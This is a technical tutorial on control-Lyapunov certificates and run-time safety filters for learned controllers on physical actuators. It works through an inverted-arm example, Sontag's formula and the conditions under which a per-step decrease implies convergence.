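# Control-Lyapunov certificates for learned controllers on physical actuators: what a per-step stability guarantee can and cannot promise

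## Plants, feedback and Lyapunov functions

A control-Lyapunov certificate is a proof that a machine under automatic control can always move closer to the condition its operators want. The chosen measure of closeness is a single number computed from the machine's current condition, and the proof shows that some available command always makes this number smaller. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that steers physical systems by measuring them and adjusting their inputs, and its core is more than a century old. Engineers now also apply it to neural networks that drive motors and valves, because training a network does not produce such a proof. A small program can compute the number at every control step and correct any command that fails to reduce it.

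### The plant and the loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a chemical reactor. Its state is the set of variables that, together with future inputs, determine what it does next. For a single swinging joint, these are the angle and the angular speed. An actuator is a device that acts on the plant, such as a motor or a valve, and a command is the value the controller sends to it at one step. The actuator's action can differ from the command. For example, a motor commanded to produce 5 newton-metres of torque may deliver 4.

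A controller that plays back a fixed list of commands runs in open loop. A feedback controller computes each command from a fresh measurement of the plant, and plant and controller together form a closed loop. *Physical AI*, a survey monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), gives the example of an arm that picks up an object of unknown mass. A precomputed torque cannot correct for the extra weight, whereas a feedback controller measures the altered motion and compensates. But a feedback correction that arrives late or is too strong can push the plant past its target by more each time, so a feedback loop is no evidence of stability.

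Many plants have what engineers call the control-affine form,

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state and u the command. The term f(x) is the motion under zero command, and g(x) sets how strongly and in which direction the command acts. Both may depend on the state in complicated ways, but the command itself enters only as a multiplier. Robot arms fit this form. The joint torques appear as a plain sum with gravity and the velocity terms in the equation of motion, so solving for the accelerations leaves the torques multiplied by the inverse of the inertia matrix. The form is convenient because, for any smooth function V of the state, the chain rule gives

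dV/dt = ∇V·f(x) + (∇V·g(x))u.

For a fixed state, the right-hand side is affine in u. Finding which commands make V decrease therefore takes only a few multiplications, so the check can run at every control step.

### An arm that falls over

A small plant will carry the worked examples from here on. It starts from the pendulum in Tedrake (2024), *Underactuated Robotics*, the notes for a course at MIT. A mass m on a rod of length l, with friction b and motor torque u, obeys

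ml²·d²θ/dt² + b·dθ/dt + mgl·sin θ = u,

where θ is the angle from hanging straight down and g here is the acceleration due to gravity. If the friction is very heavy (Tedrake suggests molasses), the acceleration term hardly matters. What remains is b·dθ/dt = u − mgl·sin θ, and the angle alone is the state.

Now let x be the tilt away from upright. Near the top, gravity pulls the arm further over with a torque of about mgl·x. Measuring torque in units of mgl and time in units of b/(mgl) removes the constants, and adding an unknown disturbance torque d, from a gust or a nudge, gives the running example:

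dx/dt = x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.1.

This equation is control-affine with f(x) = x and g(x) = 1, plus the disturbance. The motor's maximum torque equals the torque gravity exerts on the arm when it is horizontal. At large tilts, x and sin x differ noticeably, but the examples treat the linear equation as exact.

With u = 0, the arm falls over. If nothing disturbs it, the tilt is x(t) = x(0)eᵗ, so an arm that starts 0.01 radians (about half a degree) off upright reaches a tilt of 1 radian after 4.6 units of time. An arm that starts exactly upright under a steady push of 0.1 reaches the same tilt after 2.4 units. The upright position is an unstable equilibrium, since an undisturbed arm placed exactly there would stay, but any small tilt would grow.

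The feedback law u = −2x corrects this by turning the equation into dx/dt = −x + d. Without a disturbance, the tilt then shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time. Beyond a tilt of 0.5, the law requires more torque than the motor can produce, so the motor applies its maximum.

### From energy to Lyapunov functions

We can write down the solution for this arm and see that it returns to upright. This is not possible for most plants. Even an ordinary pendulum without friction or torque leads to elliptic integrals, which give little insight. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to establish stability without solving the equation of motion, and the energy of a pendulum with friction shows how it works.

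Take the pendulum in its full form, with moderate friction and no motor. Its energy, kinetic plus potential, is E = ½ml²(dθ/dt)² − mgl·cos θ. Differentiating gives

dE/dt = (dθ/dt)·(ml²·d²θ/dt² + mgl·sin θ) = −b(dθ/dt)²,

because the equation of motion makes the bracket equal to −b·dθ/dt. Energy therefore never rises. It has a lowest value, at the bottom of the swing, and it falls whenever the pendulum is moving. That nearly proves that the pendulum comes to rest. The gap is at the turning points, where the speed is zero and the energy for an instant stops falling. Tedrake closes it with an argument known as LaSalle's theorem: the pendulum cannot remain at a turning point, so the loss resumes a moment later, and the only places where it can stay without losing energy are its equilibria. Adding the constant mgl to E makes the energy zero at the bottom without changing any of this.

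A Lyapunov function generalises this energy. Fix a controller π, so that u = π(x), and put the target at x = 0, where the closed loop has an equilibrium. A smooth function V is a Lyapunov function on a region around the target if it meets three conditions:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region;
- dV/dt = ∇V·(f(x) + g(x)π(x)) < 0 at every other state in the region.

V need not be a physical energy; any function that meets the conditions will do. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) call it a generalised energy in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*. If the third condition holds only with ≤ in place of <, as for the pendulum, the target is still stable in the sense of Lyapunov. This means that for any tolerance around the target, however tight, there is a starting neighbourhood from which the state never leaves that tolerance. Asymptotic stability also requires the state to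 converge to the target, which the strict inequality ensures.

The proof uses sublevel sets of V. The sublevel set for a value c contains every state where V is at most c. If V is bowl-shaped, this is the part of the bowl below a waterline at height c. If V cannot rise, a state that starts in a sublevel set stays in it. Given a tolerance, one can choose c low enough that the whole sublevel set lies within the tolerance. Any neighbourhood of the target that fits inside that set can then serve as the starting neighbourhood.

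The same sets bear on how far from the target a controller still works. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. A bounded sublevel set on which V falls strictly everywhere except at the target lies inside that region. For the undisturbed arm, with u = −2x cut off at the motor's limit, take V = x²/2, so that dV/dt = x(x + u):

- up to a tilt of 0.5, dV/dt = −x², which is negative;
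- between 0.5 and 1 the motor gives its full torque and dV/dt = x(x − 1), still negative but shrinking in size as x nears 1;
- beyond 1, gravity exceeds the motor's torque, V rises, and the arm falls.

By symmetry, the same holds on the other side. The region of attraction is exactly the interval from −1 to 1, and the sublevel sets of V fill it. In plants with more state variables, the largest usable sublevel set usually covers only part of the region of attraction, and V cannot establish whether a state outside that set belongs to the region.

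Finding V is the hard part. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial for both fields, that no general recipe exists. Linear plants are easier because V can be a quadratic form xᵀPx, which engineers can check with one matrix inequality. For other plants, they long built V by hand, with skill and a good deal of luck.

A Lyapunov function is also specific to one controller, so the third condition must be checked again after any retraining. A control-Lyapunov function requires only that at each state some allowed command makes V fall, so a program can test any command, whatever its source.

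### What training and testing establish

A learned policy is a controller that comes out of training instead of a derivation from the plant's equations. In robotics it is usually a deep neural network. Some policies learn by imitating demonstrations, others by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to collect more of a numerical reward. As Vernade and colleagues set it out, the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises is

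E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, the discount factor γ is below 1, and the average E runs over starting states drawn from some distribution as well as over chance events along the way. Stability is a claim about every state in a region. A policy can score close to the maximum and still fail on states that the distribution rarely produces, while states it never produces, directly or in the course of a run, contribute nothing to the score.

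An error over a very narrow range of tilts can stop the arm from returning to upright. Suppose a trained network reproduces u = −2x everywhere except between tilts of 0.303 and 0.304, where it outputs +1. Every undisturbed run that starts within 0.3 of upright still returns. If the arm starts at 0.4, its tilt falls to 0.304 and stays there, because inside the band the motor pushes it away from upright. A check of dV/dt on a grid of tilts 0.01 apart would miss the fault.

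Something like this happens with real policies. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes policies trained for the Unitree G1 humanoid to cross rough terrain and imitate whole-body motions. One set of policies, trained under random disturbances to sensor readings, joint commands and motor gains, succeeded in 94.4% of simulated runs under disturbances of that kind. Their success rate fell to 0.0% when the disturbances came from a second network, which was trained to choose them within the same limits and apply them only when the robot was vulnerable, for instance as it stepped from flat ground onto stairs.

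The 94.4% success rate therefore depended on both the policy and how the disturbances were drawn. Policies trained against the attacking network did far better under attack, succeeding 95.7% of the time, and fell less often on real slopes and stairs. But 95.7% is also only a success rate, measured against one particular attacker.

Longer testing strengthens the evidence slowly. *Physical AI* gives the standard bound that, after N independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/N) with 95% confidence. For 100 such trials the bound is about 3%, and it applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Searching deliberately for failures finds more of them but can still miss some, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes such searches among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification.

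In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that without a model of the plant, one would have to test the decrease of V on every possible pair of consecutive states. They replace this test with a single inequality on the average change of V along sampled runs, and prove that if the average is negative enough, the closed loop is stable with a probability that tends to 1 as the runs grow in number and length. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the distribution of states converges at a known minimum rate and that starting states cover a whole neighbourhood of the target. They demonstrated the method on a simulated cart-pole system. A guarantee that is not probabilistic requires V to decrease at every state of the region, and proving that takes a model of the plant.

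### Where the check sits in a robot

In today's robots, a learned policy usually controls the motors through other stages. The policies of Zhang and colleagues output target joint angles, and a simple feedback controller at each joint turns the difference between target and actual angle into a torque command. The motor drive, the electronics that regulate the current, then produces approximately that torque. The stages run at different speeds. *Physical AI* describes BeyondMimic, a motion controller for the G1 whose policy runs 50 times a second on state estimates that a separate program updates 500 times a second.

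The per-step check belongs between the policy and the motor drive. A component called the filter lets the policy's command through if it makes V fall fast enough, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. Everything downstream of the filter counts as part of the plant. If the filter checks target angles, its model has to include the joint controllers and drives as well as the limbs.

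*Physical AI* separates the loop that selects tasks, the local loop that regulates motion, and a protection path for emergency stops. The protection path can limit or cut actuation, and preferably runs on hardware that keeps working if the main computer crashes. Cancelling a task in software does not count as an emergency stop. Cutting the power is not always safe, either. For the inverted arm, removing the torque means u = 0, and the arm falls. A moving base may brake, but a joint that holds up a load needs controlled braking.

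The filter checks each command before the motor carries it out, using an estimated state and a model of the plant. If it runs at every step for an hour and every command passes, what can we conclude about the machine?

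## How a control-Lyapunov function certifies a command

A command that passes the filter has met one inequality at one state. The inequality comes from a control-Lyapunov function, or CLF for short. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, defines it for a control-affine plant dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u with its target at x = 0. A CLF is a smooth function V of the state such that:

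- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- V(x) grows without limit as the state moves away from the target in any direction;
- at every state other than the target, some command u gives ∇V·f(x) + (∇V·g(x))u < 0.

The second condition keeps the sublevel sets bounded. A designer who needs V to work only in some region can drop this condition and use a bounded sublevel set inside that region. If the actuator has limits, "some command" means some command within those limits.

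The definition of a Lyapunov function has the policy's own command π(x) in the last inequality, whereas a CLF requires only that a suitable command exists. An example from Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, shows how much room this leaves. A mass on a frictionless spring has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and a motor pushes it with force u, so that dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + u. Take V = (3/2)x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². The chain rule gives

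dV/dt = −x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² + (x₁ + 2x₂)u.

A large enough force of the right sign makes dV/dt negative wherever x₁ + 2x₂ ≠ 0. Where x₁ + 2x₂ = 0, the force has no effect on dV/dt, which equals −5x₂². This is negative everywhere on that line except at the target, so V is a CLF. The policy u = −x₂, which acts like friction, gives dV/dt = −x₁² − x₂², so V is also a Lyapunov function for that closed loop. Under the policy u = 0, the mass oscillates forever, but V is still a CLF because the definition does not depend on the policy.

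The strict inequality matters because a plant that no command can move would satisfy dV/dt ≤ 0, with dV/dt zero throughout. Dawson and colleagues write the basic condition with ≤ 0, but they also give a stronger form with a decay rate, which rules out this case and is the one a filter normally checks.

### The decrease condition and the filter

Write a(x) for ∇V·f(x), the rate at which V changes under zero command, and b(x) for ∇V·g(x), the leverage of the command on V. Then dV/dt = a(x) + b(x)·u, and the decrease condition dV/dt ≤ −αV becomes

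b(x)·u ≤ c(x), with c(x) = −a(x) − αV(x).

The constant α > 0 sets how fast V must fall. At a given state, a, b and c are numbers (b is a list of numbers if there are several motors), so the condition is one linear inequality in u. With one motor, the inequality sets a threshold on the command, and with several, it restricts the command to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary in the space of commands.

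The filter looks for the command u nearest to the policy's command, which we can call u₀, among those that satisfy the inequality. If b·u₀ ≤ c, then u₀ itself is the answer. Otherwise the nearest point lies on the boundary b·u = c, and the shortest way there runs perpendicular to the boundary, which is the direction of b. So u = u₀ − λb for some λ > 0. Substituting this into b·u = c gives λ = (b·u₀ − c)/|b|². Both cases fit into one formula:

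u = u₀ − [max(0, b·u₀ − c)/|b|²]·b.

Suppose two motors have b = (2, 1), the policy proposes (0.5, 0), and c = −1. Then b·u₀ = 1, which exceeds c by 2, and |b|² = 5, so λ = 0.4 and the corrected command is (−0.3, −0.4). The first motor's command changes twice as much as the second's because each unit of it has twice the effect on V.

For the inverted arm, leave out the disturbance, so that dx/dt = x + u, and take V = x² and α = 2. Then a = 2x² and b = 2x, and the condition is 2x² + 2xu ≤ −2x². For a positive tilt this reduces to u ≤ −2x. At x = 0.3 the command must be −0.6 or lower:

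| Policy's command | dV/dt under it | Required dV/dt | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.06 | −0.18 or lower | −0.6 |
| −0.8 | −0.30 | −0.18 or lower | −0.8 |

The command −0.4 would move the arm towards upright, but V would decrease at only a third of the required rate. The filter also repairs the faulty network described earlier. In the narrow band of tilts where the network outputs +1, the filter substitutes about −0.61, so the arm no longer gets stuck. Elsewhere, the network's command of −2x meets the condition with equality, and the filter leaves it unchanged.

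### Artstein's theorem and Sontag's formula

Artstein (1983), in *Stabilization with relaxed controls*, showed that a control-affine plant with no limits on the command has a smooth CLF if and only if some feedback law, smooth everywhere except perhaps at the target, makes the target asymptotically stable from every starting state.

If such a law exists, older theorems supply a smooth Lyapunov function for the closed loop. That function is a CLF because the law itself provides a command that makes it decrease. The converse is harder to prove, because a CLF guarantees that each state has a good command, one that makes the function decrease, but not that the commands chosen at neighbouring states fit together into a continuous law. Artstein's proof blends good commands into a continuous law, which works because the good commands at any state form a half-space, and any average of two commands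 in a half-space is also in it.

When the command enters the equation in a more complicated way, blending can fail. Sontag gives the example

dx/dt = x·[(u − 1)² − (x − 1)]·[(u + 1)² + (x − 2)].

With V = x², every state has a good command. Between x = 0 and x = 1, all good commands lie in an interval around −1, and beyond x = 2 they all lie in an interval around +1. Between x = 1 and x = 2, both intervals contain good commands, but commands in the gap between them make V rise. Any stabilising law must therefore jump across the gap somewhere. For plants of this kind, Artstein's theorem needs relaxed controls, which are mixtures of commands that an actuator can approximate by switching rapidly between them.

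Artstein's proof gives no usable formula for the feedback law. Sontag's 1989 paper supplied one that needs only a and b. For a single motor it is

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b, with u = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting it into dV/dt = a + bu gives dV/dt = −√(a² + b⁴). This is negative at every state other than the target, because a and b cannot both be zero there if V is a CLF. Although the formula divides by b, the command goes to zero as b approaches zero away from the target, because a is negative there and the numerator shrinks faster than b. With several motors, the formula becomes u = −[(a + √(a² + |b|⁴))/|b|²]·b.

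Sontag obtained the formula by treating a and b at each fixed state as the coefficients of a one-dimensional linear plant, dy/dt = ay + bu, and minimising the integral of u² + qy². With q = 1, the result has b² under the root in place of b⁴. That version also makes V fall, but it can be discontinuous at the target. For the inverted arm with V = x², it gives a torque close to −1 at a tiny positive tilt and close to +1 at a tiny negative one, so the motor would slam back and forth around upright. Choosing q = b² puts more relative weight on the size of the command where the leverage is small, and this produces the b⁴. For the arm,

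u = −(2x² + √(4x⁴ + 16x⁴))/(2x) = −(1 + √5)x ≈ −3.24x,

which goes smoothly to zero at upright.

Even the b⁴ version is continuous at the target only if V has the small control property: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, at every state within δ of the target except the target itself, some command smaller than ε makes V fall. The arm has this property, since at tilt x an opposing torque slightly greater than |x| is enough. The plant dx/dt = x + x²u lacks it because the actuator's effect shrinks with x² near the target, so V = x² falls only if the command opposes the deviation with a size greater than 1/|x|. V is still a CLF, but the commands needed to make it fall grow without bound as the state approaches zero. Sontag proved that the formula is continuous at the target when V has the small control property, and that no stabilising law that is smooth elsewhere can be continuous at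 the target unless some CLF has the property.

At a tilt of 0.3, Sontag's formula commands −0.97, beyond the filter's threshold of −0.6. The formula stays clear of the boundary because, as *Construction of Universal Safe Stabilizing Formulas with Weighted Centroid Methodology* (2026) explains, it can be read as a weighted average over all the commands that make V fall. The filter stops at the boundary because it is meant to change the policy's command as little as possible. Sontag's formula does not use the policy's command and is a complete controller by itself. It guarantees that V falls, but not at the rate α. To guarantee the rate as well, one can replace a with a + αV, provided that this sum is negative wherever b = 0 away from the target.

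Doubling V doubles a, b and αV, so the filter's threshold stays the same, but the command from Sontag's formula changes. For the arm, the formula gives −2.41x with V = x²/2 and −3.24x with V = x². The first law minimises the integral of x² + u² along the motion, and the second minimises the integral of 4x² + u². Designers can use this dependence on V to choose how the controller behaves. In *Control Lyapunov Functions for Optimality in Sontag-Type Control*, Bongard and Lohmann (2026) take V from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. They show that the resulting Sontag-type controller minimises a quadratic cost of this kind around the target and stabilises a region at least as large as the LQR design does.

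Robots often have to satisfy several inequalities at once, such as one for stability and others for avoiding obstacles. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) extends the idea to multiple inequalities with a controller that varies smoothly with their coefficients. For one motor and a single CLF inequality, this controller reduces to Sontag's formula. *Universal formulas for feedback stabilization with respect to Minkowski balls* (2000) gives explicit formulas for some kinds of limited command.

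### Where the command has no leverage

The filter's formula divides by |b|², so it is undefined where b = 0. For the arm, b is zero only at upright, where V is already zero. Most plants have more state variables than motors, and then b is zero at other states too. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, point out that for a robot with n motors, b = 0 is a set of n equations in all the state variables, so its solutions typically form a surface. With one motor and two state variables, position and velocity, they form a curve.

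The simplest such plant is the double integrator, a unit mass pushed along a frictionless track: dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u. The obvious candidate is V = x₁² + x₂². It gives

dV/dt = 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂u,

which is zero on the whole line x₂ = 0, whatever the command. If the mass is at rest away from the target, a force changes its velocity at once but its position only later, and V does not begin to fall at that instant. This V is therefore not a CLF.

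The function V = x₁² + x₂² can still prove stability for a particular controller. Under u = −x₁ − x₂, the mass behaves like one on a spring with friction, dV/dt = −2x₂², and LaSalle's argument from the pendulum completes the proof. But V does not work as a per-step check. If the filter requires dV/dt ≤ 0, a policy that outputs zero force while the mass is at rest at x₁ = 1 passes at every step, and the mass never moves. If the filter requires dV/dt ≤ −αV, no command passes in that state.

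Adding a cross term repairs V. With V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²,

a = 2x₁x₂ + x₂² and b = x₁ + 2x₂.

Now the leverage vanishes on the line x₁ = −2x₂, where the mass is moving towards the target. There V = 3x₂² and a = −3x₂², so V falls at a rate equal to V. The decrease condition therefore holds on this line exactly when α ≤ 1, however strong the motor is.

When α > 1, a command can still satisfy the condition slightly off the line, but it must be very large in magnitude. For example, with α = 1.2 and x₂ = 1, the condition is u ≤ −58 at x₁ = −1.99 and u ≥ 62 at x₁ = −2.01, and no command satisfies it at x₁ = −2. A real filter would swing between the motor's extremes as the mass crossed the line.

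With α = 1 these spikes disappear, because a + V factors into (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂) and the decrease condition becomes

(x₁ + 2x₂)(u + x₁ + x₂) ≤ 0.

The command must be at most −(x₁ + x₂) on one side of the line and at least that on the other, so a smaller jump remains. If the policy outputs zero and x₂ = 1, the filter leaves the command at zero when x₁ = −1.99 but changes it to 1.01 when x₁ = −2.01. With α = 0.9, the filter accepts zero on both sides and the jump disappears. Continuity matters because the standard theorems guaranteeing exactly one closed-loop motion from each starting state assume a locally Lipschitz control law, meaning that commands at nearby states differ at most in proportion to the distance between those states. *Parameter-Dependent Control Lyapunov Functions for Stabilizing Nonlinear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2025) proves this property for the smallest command that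 satisfies the decrease condition. The proof requires b to stay away from zero near any state where the command must be nonzero, and this no longer holds when α is exactly at its limit.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Where b ≠ 0, the half-space of good commands is never empty. Where b = 0, the command drops out and the condition reads a ≤ −αV. So, if the motors have no limits, the filter can find a command at every state exactly when

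a(x) ≤ −αV(x) at every state where b(x) = 0.

Wherever the motors cannot affect V, the uncontrolled motion must already decrease it fast enough. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that this rule is necessary and sufficient, and their training procedure lowers α when sampled states suggest that the rule might be violated.

Another remedy, besides lowering α, is to change V. For the double integrator, one choice is V = x₁² + (x₂ + kx₁)² with k > 0. The leverage vanishes where x₂ = −kx₁, and there V = x₁² and dV/dt = 2x₁x₂ = −2kV, so any α up to 2k is feasible. A larger k allows faster convergence but requires larger forces. If the mass starts at rest at x₁ = 1 and α = 2k, the condition is u ≤ −(1 + k²), so the force must have magnitude at least 2 for k = 1 and at least 10 for k = 3.

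Some plants have no smooth control-Lyapunov function. Sontag describes a shopping cart that can roll forwards and backwards and turn, but cannot slide sideways. It can reach any position and orientation by manoeuvring, but a theorem by Roger Brockett shows that no continuous feedback law can stabilise it at a chosen position and orientation, because near the target the cart cannot produce a small velocity in every direction. With zero command the cart stands still, so a = 0 everywhere. Every smooth candidate V must also have states away from the target where b = 0, and at those states no command makes V fall. Designers of wheeled robots with this constraint can use a V with kinks, a feedback law with jumps, or a continuous law that depends on time as well as state. They can also choose a less demanding target, such as a position with no fixed orientation.

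When V is a neural network, the states where b = 0 no longer form a line that can be written down explicitly. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, searched for violations numerically. They drew random states, moved each one onto the surface b = 0, and checked the sign of a there. They found no violations for any of their trained networks on two plants with two state variables each, even in a region 1.4 times as wide as the training region. They add that this search is not a formal certificate because it can miss a small region of violations.

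### Filtering a policy or training it together with V

Engineers use CLFs with learned policies in two main ways. One is run-time filtering, in which they fix V before deployment and can use a policy from any source. V depends on the plant rather than the policy, so it remains valid when someone retrains or replaces the policy. However, the filter has to run for as long as the machine does, and it needs a model and a state estimate good enough to compute a and b.

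With one inequality and no command limits, the filter needs only the closed formula. Additional constraints turn the search for the nearest command into a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which a solver handles at each step. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Close Proximity Operations* (2026) uses such a program to correct a neural network that steers a spacecraft. The constraints cover the thrusters' limits, the decrease of V, and a control barrier function, which keeps the state inside a safe set. Since these can conflict, the program may relax the decrease condition by an amount δ, at a penalty proportional to δ², but it may not relax the safety constraint. The solver can therefore return a command under which V falls too slowly or even rises. Checking whether the decrease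 condition held during a run requires a record of δ at every step as well as the solver's reports of success.

The other way is to train the policy and V together, so that the policy's own commands satisfy the decrease condition. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, do this in discrete time, where the plant moves from state x to state F(x, u) in one step and the condition is V(F(x, u)) < V(x). The inequality is then generally no longer linear in u, so a run-time filter would lose its simple formula, but training needs only the policy's own command. The training loss at a sampled state is

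max(0, V(F(x, π(x))) − V(x) + δ),

which is zero once V falls by at least δ, here a chosen margin. Some of their network designs make V positive away from the target by construction, so that only the decrease remains to be learned.

Training both networks from random starting weights often fails, because a random policy can make the closed loop unstable, and then no V can decrease along the loop's motion. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the policy to imitate an LQR controller, then train V to decrease under that policy, and finally adjust both together. During training, a search algorithm looks for states where V increases and adds them to the training data. At the end, a formal verifier checks the whole region, and any counterexamples go back into training. If verification succeeds, V is a Lyapunov function for this policy, and the machine needs no filter as long as the model is right.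 Even a small change to the policy's weights requires verifying again.

Pauli and Barreau build the correction into the policy. They start from a linear law u = −Kx and add a term of the same form as the filter's, which acts only where the linear law fails to reduce V fast enough. They divide by |b|² + ε instead of |b|², with a small ε > 0, so that the command stays defined where b = 0. The correction then makes up only the fraction |b|²/(|b|² + ε) of the shortfall. For the arm with V = x² and ε = 0.01, that is 97% at a tilt of 0.3 but less than 4% at a tilt of 0.01. Close to the target, nearly all of the command therefore comes from the linear law, which Pauli and Barreau prove stabilises the plant there. Farther out, they train V and the correction to shrink the remaining shortfall. Their proof of stability from every starting state holds only if a check after training shows that this shortfall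 is small enough everywhere.

A CLF can also guide training without constraining the policy. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, fix V in advance and train with a cost of the form

βV + ρ·max(0, dV/dt + λV),

where β and ρ are positive weights and λ is the desired rate of decrease. They prove that the policy with the lowest total discounted cost brings all states near the target to it exponentially fast, and they used rewards of this kind to train a humanoid robot to walk. The theorem covers the optimal policy, which training only approximates. It also leaves that policy free to let V fall too slowly, or even rise, for a while if this lowers the total cost. What must fall along its motion is the optimal total cost, seen as a function of the current state. A filter that checked V at every step could therefore override commands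 from a policy that is in fact stable.

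## From a decrease at every step to a claim about the whole run

The filter checks one inequality at one state, but its users want to know whether the machine will reach its target. Manganaris and colleagues give the usual short version of the inference: V always decreases along the motion, so it eventually reaches zero. That is too quick, because a number can fall forever without approaching zero, and V can approach zero while the machine moves away from its target. If every command passed, the state converges to the target provided that:

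- V falls at a uniform rate, for instance by at least a fixed fraction of its current value at each step;
- the state stays in the region where the designer has established the decrease condition;
- V is small when the state is close to the target, and only then;
- the same V applies from the start of the run to the end.

### The comparison lemma

Suppose that dV/dt ≤ −αV at every moment of a run, with the same α > 0 throughout. Define W(t) = e^(αt)V(t). By the product rule,

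dW/dt = e^(αt)(dV/dt + αV) ≤ 0,

so W never rises. Hence e^(αt)V(t) ≤ V(0), and dividing by e^(αt) gives

V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−αt).

In discrete time the condition is V_{k+1} ≤ (1 − a)V_k, with a between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies the bound by 1 − a, so V_k ≤ (1 − a)^k V_0. With a = 0.01, V halves within 69 steps, or about 1.4 seconds at 50 steps per second.

For the undisturbed arm with V = x² and α = 2, the lemma gives |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−t). An arm that starts at a tilt of 0.5 is within 0.01 of upright after about 3.9 units of time. The bound never reaches zero, so "converges" means that the tilt eventually stays below any positive tolerance.

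*Nonlinear Systems and Control Lecture 3* (Schuster, 2024) states the general comparison lemma for any right-hand side f(t, v) that is continuous in t and locally Lipschitz in v. If dv/dt ≤ f(t, v), and y solves dy/dt = f(t, y) from a starting value no lower than v's, then v(t) ≤ y(t) for as long as y exists. To prove it, suppose that v rises above y, and let s be the last time before this when they were equal. After s the gap z = v − y is positive, and dz/dt ≤ f(t, v) − f(t, y) ≤ Lz for some constant L. The multiplication trick, now with e^(−Lt), gives z(t) ≤ z(s)e^(L(t−s)) = 0, which contradicts z > 0.

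If V has kinks, an upper right-hand derivative replaces dV/dt. But *Contraction Analysis of Holomorphic Dynamical Systems via the Intrinsic Kobayashi Metric* (2026) stresses that V must be continuous along the run. The right-hand derivative can be negative even where V jumps upward, so the inequality can hold despite the jump.

Nothing in these proofs depends on how the controller chose its commands. They use only the values of V along the run.

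### A rate that does not fade

The sequence V_k = 0.1 + 0.1/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, starts at 0.2 and falls at every step but never goes below 0.1. The drop at step k is 0.1/(k(k + 1)), and the drops add up to only 0.1. With V = x², the arm's tilt would shrink from 0.45 towards 0.32 and get no closer to upright. A filter that required only some decrease would pass every step, while one that required a decrease of at least 1% would pass the first nine steps and reject the tenth.

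For a fixed, continuous closed loop on a compact (closed and bounded) set, strict decrease is nevertheless enough to drive V to zero. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control Lecture 4*, proves this by contradiction. Suppose V settles at some level c > 0. The state then stays in the shell where V lies between c and V(0). On this shell dV/dt is a continuous function of the state and negative everywhere, so it has a largest value −γ < 0. V therefore falls by at least γ per unit of time and drops below c in finite time, which contradicts the assumption. For the arm under u = −2x, with V = x², dV/dt is at most −0.2 between V = 0.2 and V = 0.1, so the arm leaves this shell within half a unit of time.

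The value of γ depends on the shell and can shrink towards zero near the target, so strict decrease gives no useful limit on how long convergence takes. Under the policy u = −x − x³, the arm obeys dx/dt = −x³, and V = x² satisfies dV/dt = −2V². The tilt converges, but from 0.5 it takes about 5,000 units of time to come within 0.01 of upright, compared with 3.9 under u = −2x. *Input-to-State Stability of time-varying infinite-dimensional control systems* (2024) covers such cases with a comparison principle for dV/dt ≤ −θ(V), where θ is any continuous function that is positive for V > 0. The principle gives a bound on V that depends only on its starting value and the elapsed time, and that tends to zero as time passes.

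A policy with memory can defeat Schuster's argument, because dV/dt is then no longer a function of the plant's state alone. Let the arm start at a tilt of 0.5 under

u = −x − 0.2e^(−t).

The tilt is then 0.3 + 0.2e^(−t), so V = x² falls at every moment, but the arm ends up leaning at 0.3. This policy needs a clock, which could come from a recurrent neural network, a network that carries numbers over from each step to the next. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, rule out such cases by requiring V to fall at every step by at least W(x), a fixed continuous function of the state that is positive away from the target.

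Another remedy is to count the controller's memory as part of the state. The strict condition then fails in the example, because V does not fall when the tilt is 0.3 and the clock has run down. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) treat memory this way in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. Their controllers include an observer, a network that carries an estimate of the state from step to step and corrects it with sensor readings. They define V on both the plant's state and the estimation error, and verify its decrease over both.

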